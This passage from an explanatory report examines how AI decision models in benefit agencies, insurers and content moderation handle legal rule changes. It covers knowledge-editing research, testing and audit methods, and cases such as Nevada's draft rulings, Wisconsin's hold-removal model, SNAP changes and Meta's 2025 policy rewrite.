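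Supplying a passage had a larger effect than editing the model. Even the unedited model chose the new answer 88.5% of the time when given a passage that supported it, while the AlphaEdit model chose the new answer only about 6% of the time when the passage supported the old one. After the researchers edited in a conflicting answer and then restored the first edit, the AlphaEdit model chose the restored answer 56.8% of the time, down from 79.4%. The same problem could arise when a legislature lowers a limit and later reverses the change.

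These tests all rely on the model's outputs. Other researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) studied edited models that return to the old fact when the prompt contains certain text. It traced part of the effect to later attention modules, which carry information from one word to another and still brought the old fact to the point where the answer begins. So an edit can leave the old fact in place elsewhere in the model.

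Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. They trained it on general knowledge, then applied it to statements of the old and new facts. When the model had been trained on invented documents, the probe usually classified the new fact as true and the old one as false. But it did the same when the new fact was only in the prompt, even though prompted models often abandoned that fact under pressure. A good result on this probe is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change.

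A stricter probe tested for any difference between planted false facts and genuine knowledge. It detected most planted facts, but none about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and only two of the five about plausible earlier events. Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference doesn't mean the model treats the fact as false. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have responded to that difference.

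Sutradhar and Roger instead mapped activations from the middle layers to words, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words appeared often when the original model dealt with a false fact from its prompt. After the model was trained on thousands of planted facts, they appeared no more often for those facts than for true ones. The researchers had also trained one version to stop naming the prompt as its source, and they warn that training against a measure makes it harder to trust. An agency that adjusted its model until a probe gave the desired result would likewise have less reason to trust the probe.

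None of these studies involved a real amendment or a model that had to keep an old rule for earlier cases. The housing model should still store the old limit for the June appeal, so finding "2,000" in its activations would not show that the update had failed. A useful measurement would have to show that the old limit influences the October decision, and the paired test on dates already checks that more directly.

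### Comparing the old and new versions

Before release, the agency can also run the old and new models on the same recent applications and look at every decision that changed. It doesn't need correct decisions for the whole set, because the rule change determines which decisions should differ. Here is an invented result for 1,000 applications under the October date:

| Monthly income | Applications | Decisions that should change | Decisions that changed |
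|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,700 | 500 | 0 | 5 |
| 1,700 to just under 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| 2,000 or more | 400 | 0 | 2 |

The update left 11 errors, even though the total of 103 changes is close to the expected 100. The updated model would still give four households a grant under the old limit, and it changed seven decisions that should have stayed the same. Comparing the two versions can't reveal mistakes that both make, so the four groups of test cases are still needed.

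The same check is useful when the model changes but the rule doesn't. Blier-Wong (*Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, 2026) recommends it to insurers that use an outside company's model to read claim files and then use the results in their own cost calculations. A new version may extract facts more accurately but represent them differently, and the insurer may then have to refit its calculation. Blier-Wong also advises measuring the effect on reserves or coverage offers, because a small numerical difference inside the model can still change a decision.

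Some changes come without notice. According to Blier-Wong, a provider can alter settings such as the computing power spent on reasoning while keeping the same version name. Earlier tests may then overstate how well the current service works, and the insurer may be unable to reproduce them. He therefore argues that insurers need access to a fixed version and information about changes to the service. The paper proposes these checks but does not test them.

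Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so Blier-Wong suggests repeating each calculation. If two runs of the old housing model give different decisions on 1% of applications, about ten of the 1,000 decisions will change even without an update.

### Parallel running, staged release and later audit

In parallel running, the new model processes real applications while caseworkers make the decisions without seeing its output. Their decisions provide an independent check, which drift detectors often lack. About 167 of the roughly 1,670 applications the agency receives each month are affected, so collecting 300 affected cases takes just under two months.

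A staged release gives the new model a small share of the work first. This limits the damage from a bad update, but it finds errors slowly. If the model handles a random 10% of applications, it will receive about 17 affected cases a month, and reaching 300 will take about a year and a half. The agency could instead have staff review every affected case in the first weeks and only a sample of the rest.

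The agency also has to decide who handles the other 90% in the meantime. The old model can't do so safely after 1 July, so the agency can't simply switch back to it if the new one fails. Caseworkers or a short program with both limits could take over the affected cases. Blier-Wong adds that a fallback from another supplier may share the original's defect if both services rely on the same underlying model.

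Audits have to continue after the release, because later updates can undo earlier ones. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts are more easily lost in further training than facts a model learned originally. It suggests this is because an edit is concentrated in a few layers, while original knowledge is spread over many. The agency should therefore repeat all four groups of tests after every change to the model, including changes unrelated to the income limit. Each month it could also have someone decide a sample of real cases from the affected group again, without seeing the first result. If the file records which version of the rule the system applied, the auditor can search for every grant after 1 July that relied on the limit of 2,000 and check whether a June date justified it.

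## How do benefit agencies, insurers and platforms handle rule changes?

Institutions publish far more about building decision models than about updating them after a rule change. The fullest accounts come from unemployment insurance in the US states of Nevada and Wisconsin.

### Nevada's draft rulings

When someone in Nevada appeals against a decision on unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. The state's employment department has worked with Google since September 2023 on a system that drafts the ruling. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the department chose not to train a new model. Instead, an existing Google language model searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and previous appeals. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* gives the order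 of work:

1. The hearing takes place by video, and software transcribes it.
2. The system compares the transcript with past cases and with state and federal law.
3. It drafts a recommended decision in about two minutes.
4. The referee checks the findings and the cited law, then issues the final decision.

If the referee disagrees with the draft, the referee rewrites it and the department investigates the discrepancy.

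Previous appeals in the database can go out of date, as the Thai ruling on a sister's lump-sum claim did. *Transforming Public Service*, the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's entry for a government technology award, promises recommendations based on "relevant statutes and precedents". The department does not explain, there or in its statements to these reporters, whether anyone removes or labels appeals decided under superseded law.

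The contract requires a 90% success rate, meaning state workers judge nine out of ten decisions correct. The department tested the system on old appeals. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the system sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed information in some documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said staff had fixed both problems. He did not specify whether the system had cited an outdated version of the law or an unrelated section.

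Old appeals are a sound test only if someone has corrected their outcomes for later changes in the law. Even then, a system as outdated as the housing model could meet the 90% requirement.

Much therefore depends on how carefully the referees check the drafts. In May 2025 the department's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, estimated that checking a draft takes three to five minutes, but by March 2026 a spokesperson put it at 10 to 30. Stanfield also expected referees to research the law less intensively, because the system would find the right section for them. A referee who sat through the hearing can easily spot a factual mistake, but may not notice that a cited section has since changed. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the promised time savings would appear only if the review was "very cursory".

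The department also plans to use referees' decisions and feedback to refine the system. This could cause the feedback trap described earlier if the department adds rulings based on an old rule to the database, and it has not said which rulings it would add. A committee was to check the system for invented material and bias every week during development, but only every three months after launch. If a rule changed just after one meeting, the committee might not examine the change until the next, unless a referee reported it.

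It is also unclear how much the system has done so far. The 2025 accounts describe it as in use, and the award entry reports that decisions take up to 75% less time. Yet in March 2026 the department was still preparing to launch it within weeks, after delays caused by low accuracy. The earlier figures probably come from trials.

### The model that "taught itself" the rules

Wisconsin used a model on live claims much earlier. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) quotes the head of the state's unemployment division, who said the AI "taught itself all of the eligibility rules" from four million decided claims and made no mistakes. The state's auditors say the model had a narrower task and likely made many mistakes.

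When Wisconsin's workforce department can't verify part of a claim, it places a "hold" on the account until staff have looked into it. In November 2020, about 65,000 people were waiting on almost 99,000 holds. The department hired Google and another company, SpringML, to build a model that predicted whether a hold could be removed and gave each prediction a confidence score. The developers used 2.9 million holds that the department had resolved between January 2019 and November 2020, according to the Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's *State of Wisconsin FY 2020-21 Single Audit* (2022).

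Each week, staff proposed a batch of holds to remove, with a projected error rate for the whole batch, and managers approved it. The model could not deny a claim, because any hold it didn't remove stayed in place for a person to examine.

The projected error rates ranged from 5.5% to 26.8%, and the department had set no maximum. In one week of December 2020 it removed 45,913 holds at projected error rates of about 23%, so it expected more than 10,000 of those removals to be wrong. Some of the wrong removals would not have led to a payment, but these figures are still hard to reconcile with "no mistakes". Human decisions also have faults. Ho and colleagues cite federal quality reviews that find fault with 29% to 33% of decisions, but the reviews count procedural faults such as a poor explanation, so their rates aren't comparable with the department's projected error rates.

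Even a much lower error rate would not prove that the model had learned the eligibility rules, as the experiment with pensioners' claims showed. Wisconsin's department left out holds on claims under Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, a new federal programme, because there was too little history to learn from, which suggests that the model depended on past outcomes. An institution facing a new rule could take the same sensible precaution by sending the affected cases to staff.

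The model also removed a smaller share of the holds than its reputation suggests. It removed 169,257 between December 2020 and June 2021, about 6% of the 3.0 million that the department removed that fiscal year. Ho and colleagues estimate its share at 22.5% for the months when it was in use, but they spread the 3.0 million over two years. Using the one fiscal year instead gives roughly 10%.

### When Wisconsin would retrain

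The auditors criticised the department for testing the model only before release and never sampling the removed holds afterwards. The department replied that its models were still accurate. It said it would retrain them only after a major system change or a change in law or policy that altered eligibility, and that neither had happened.

The department also argued that retraining on recent data would probably make the model worse, because those data included holds that the model itself had removed. It was right to avoid this feedback problem, but it would face the same problem when the law did change. Many of the newest outcomes would come from the old model, and the holds that staff still decided would be those the model had been unsure about. To train a model on cases decided under the new rule, the department would need staff to decide a random sample of all holds without the old model's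 help.

The Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau replied that it had asked for monitoring, not retraining. A department that retrains its model only after a legal change must first recognise that the change affects the model. Regular monitoring by staff could reveal a change that the department had overlooked.

Ho and colleagues argue that such checks are a legal duty because adopting AI without evaluation probably violates due process. US courts decide how much procedure a person is owed partly by the risk that the government will wrongly take away a benefit, and an agency that has never measured its system's errors can't know that risk. If this argument is right, an evaluation done before a rule is amended should not be enough afterward.

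### Food assistance rules with no lead time

Agencies sometimes have to apply a new rule before they have instructions for it. On 4 July 2025 the US president signed a law changing SNAP, the food assistance programme that states run with federal money. The law extended work requirements to more adults and changed how energy assistance affects a household's benefit. States had to apply both changes from that day, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Questions and Answers on Quality Control (QC)* (2025).

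| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since the rules took effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July | The president signs the law, and the changes apply | 0 |
| 4 September | The federal agency sends states an overview, with detailed guidance still to come | 62 |
| 1 November | The grace period for state error rates ends | 120 |
| 14 November | The agency answers states' questions about the grace period | 133 |

The USDA Food and Nutrition Service issued the September overview, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), after more than half of the grace period had passed.

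During those 120 days, federal reviewers left mistakes caused by the new rules out of a state's error rate. The anti-hunger organisation FRAC (2025) describes the period as time for states to adjust and update their systems. But the period began on 4 July for every state, so a state that switched to the new rules on 15 October had only 17 days left, and the federal agency said it had no power to extend it. The same law will also make states with high error rates pay part of the cost of benefits.

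The federal answers cover deadlines and error rates, but not how states should change or test their software. Much of that software follows written rules instead of learning from past decisions, but it can still go out of date. Ho and colleagues describe a program that Connecticut introduced in 2021 to sort benefit renewals. It labels a renewal "no change" if the household's details match those from the last approval. If the program finds that a case needs no review, eligibility workers don't have to verify its work.

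That shortcut is safe only while the rules stay the same. Under the 2025 law, a 60-year-old whose address, income and household are the same as last year may have to meet a work requirement that didn't apply before, so identical facts can lead to a different decision. A program of this kind would also need to check whether any rule had changed since the last approval. Connecticut may have added such a check, but the published description predates the law.

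In November 2025 the rules changed faster still. During a federal government shutdown, the amount that states should pay changed several times in ten days, as National Governors Association's *SNAP HR1 Implementation and Shutdown Timeline* (2026) shows:

- On 5 November the federal agency set maximum benefits at 65% of normal, replacing the previous day's cut to 50%.
- On 6 November a court ordered full benefits, and the next day the agency said it was working to provide them.
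- On 8 November, after the Supreme Court had paused the order, the agency told states to go back to 65%.
- On 13 November, with the shutdown over, it told states to proceed with full benefits for December.

No model could have learned these amounts from decided cases in time, whereas a program that calculates benefits needs only a new percentage. Acting quickly also carried a risk, because some states had already sent out files for full payments when the agency declared on 8 November that they had acted without authorisation. To defend or correct such a payment later, a state needs a record of the instruction its system was following when it sent the file.

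States have had more notice of changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The 2025 law requires most states that expanded the programme to apply a work requirement by 1 January 2027, almost 18 months after its signing, although states can ask for more time. In May 2024, 48 states could already decide some applications on the spot, and 28 of them had mostly automated the process. With the longer notice, states can run old applications through the new rules before anyone loses coverage.

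### Coverage rules and claims models

Health insurers face both scheduled and unexpected rule changes. In the United States, new diagnosis codes take effect every October and most new procedure codes every January. Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65, also revises which treatments it covers, and private insurers revise their own policies. When a new code replaces an old one, it is missing from the past claims used to train a model. A change to the conditions for payment can be harder to detect if the code stays the same, because the claim resembles earlier ones and the model may give the old answer.

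In a February 2024 memo, the federal Medicare agency allowed the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans to use algorithms to assist with coverage decisions, but held them responsible for the results. An insurer must base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. It may add its own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and it must publish any it adds. The memo also bars insurers from using AI to change the published criteria over time.

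A model that kept applying a withdrawn criterion would seem to break these rules, because it would deny care for a reason no longer in the published criteria. But the memo sets no deadline for retesting a model after the criteria change.

There seems to be no publicly documented case of a claims model applying withdrawn criteria. The best-known lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a model that estimates how long patients need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth put the model's predictions ahead of doctors' judgement, which is a different fault. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that the problem is rare, because a patient who receives a denial usually can't tell whether a model was involved, let alone which year's rules it had learned.

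Public data on the question are also limited. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (Gartner, 2025) collects 8,311 documents with 419 million words, including statutes, contracts, Medicare and Medicaid coverage rules, and summaries of appeals. Each document has tags, so a caseworker can restrict a search to, say, binding rules for Medicaid in New York and be certain of excluding Ohio law. The legal documents include both current and former law, but Gartner's example filters only by state and programme, so it would not separate last year's New York rule from this year's.

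Gartner also used past appeals in New York and California to train models that predict whether an independent reviewer will overturn a denial. The model receives a short description of the case and, optionally, the type of insurance and the state, but no date. Gartner acknowledges that the governing law and policies change over time, so many inputs have no single correct answer. In California, for example, reviewers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials by state-regulated commercial plans for Harvoni, a hepatitis C drug. If those plans later adopted the reviewers' standard, the remaining denials might be much better justified, but a model trained on the older appeals would still predict that reviewers will overturn them.

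*Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (Campos, Martins and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer prototype that combines a model that estimates the risk of a denial with a search through insurers' policies. A language model writes the report and cites the policies. In the researchers' test, 214 of 216 policy citations were valid. But the risk model learned from about 79,000 past claims, so the system can look up the current policy and still give an outdated prediction.

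If an insurer stopped requiring prior approval for a scan, staff could replace the policy document and the report would cite the new text correctly. But the risk model would still associate missing approval with denial, so the same report could give a high risk of denial and advise the hospital to obtain an approval that is no longer required. Campos and colleagues did not test a policy change. They used synthetic claims and fictional insurers, so their prototype doesn't show what real insurers do.

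### What Meta changed in January 2025

Meta's rewrite of its hate speech policy on 7 January 2025 permitted some posts that its classifiers had learned to remove. In its announcement, the company estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes. It described three changes to automated enforcement:

- Automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and fraud. For less severe ones, Meta would wait for a user's report.
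- Classifiers would need much higher confidence before removing a post.
- Language models would give a second opinion on some posts before Meta acted.

Meta did not say in the announcement whether or when it would retrain its hate speech classifiers on the new policy text. Raising the confidence threshold is quick, but it doesn't train a classifier on the new exemptions. Suppose the old classifier gives a score of 96% both to a newly permitted post and to one that denies the Holocaust, which the policy still bans. Meta would remove both posts at a threshold of 90% and leave both up at 98%.

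Meta later reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. This figure doesn't show how well the systems apply the new exemptions, because removing fewer posts would reduce wrongful removals even if no classifier had learned the new policy.

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticised the company in April 2025 for announcing the changes hastily and without publishing any prior assessment of their effect on human rights. It asked Meta to assess that effect and report on its progress every six months.

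Two earlier Board cases show how automation can preserve an outdated or mistaken decision. In the first, someone posted a Holocaust denial meme on Instagram in September 2020, a month before Meta banned such content. When a user appealed in May 2023 against Meta's decision to leave the post up, the company's software automatically closed the appeal under an emergency policy from the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic. The policy was no longer needed, but because it was still in force, no one reviewed the post under the ban, which was by then more than two years old.

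The second case, decided in 2022, involved a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. Meta had wrongly added it to a bank of banned images, and software removed every matching post. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case. The Board recommended that a high rate of successful appeals trigger a review of the image in the bank. No policy had changed, but a case library would have the same weakness after a rule change if successful appeals corrected individual posts but not the stored case.

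### Must anyone test again after a rule change?

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, when a high-risk system has a "substantial modification". High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and those that help judges apply the law. A modification is substantial if the provider had not planned for it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025.

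The definition covers changes to the system, not to the law it applies. If the housing agency left its model unchanged on 1 July, the new rule would not count as a modification, even though a tenth of the model's decisions would now be wrong. If the agency retrained the model, it might need a new assessment. The Act's general duties on accuracy and monitoring should still apply to the outdated model.

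US insurance regulators take a looser approach. In December 2023, their national association issued a model bulletin that individual states can adopt. It says insurers are expected to validate and retest AI systems "as necessary", which leaves the timing to each insurer. The bulletin's definition of model drift includes changes in definitions between the training data and the data the model is used on, so a revised coverage rule could count as drift.

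The US Food and Drug Administration's process for medical devices is a more practical model. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with the device itself. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and their likely benefits and risks. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

A benefit agency could write a similar plan for amendments. It can't know the next income limit, but it can expect the limit to change. It can decide in advance who will relabel old cases, which groups of test cases the new model must pass, and who will handle affected applications if the model fails. The EU's definition allows for this, because changes that the provider planned in the first assessment don't count as substantial. An amendment that introduced a new condition, such as a cap on savings,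 might fall outside the plan and need a full assessment.

### Who corrects the decisions already made?

Finding a stale rule and fixing the model does not correct the wrong decisions people have already received. Who bears the loss from those decisions depends on the programme and on whether the error was in the person's favour.

| Programme | Household received too much | Household received too little |
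|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin unemployment insurance | The state may not recover money it paid through its own error | The claimant can appeal |
| SNAP | The state normally has to recover the money, even if the error was its own | The state restores lost benefits, usually for up to 12 months |

If Wisconsin's unemployment programme and SNAP both kept using an outdated model that overpaid people, unemployment claimants could keep the money, but SNAP households could have to repay it even though they had no way of noticing the mistake. The 120-day grace period in 2025 applied only to states' error rates, so it did not by itself determine what a household owed or was owed.

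Appeals rely on the person who received a wrong decision to suspect an error and challenge it. The court's power to correct errors can also be limited. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a Nevada court can't replace a referee's view of the facts with its own, so an invented fact in a draft ruling could survive an appeal to the court. Courts are usually freer to correct the use of an outdated statute, which is a question of law, but only if the claimant or the judge notices it.

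An Oversight Board decision binds Meta for the post in question. Meta has also committed to applying the decision to identical posts in a similar context when it is technically able to. This commitment doesn't cover posts that broke the same outdated rule in different words.

An institution could search its records for affected cases and reopen them itself. Wisconsin would have found this difficult. It knew that about 23% of the holds it removed in one week of December 2020 were probably wrong, but managers had approved the removals in bulk, and nobody had checked which ones.
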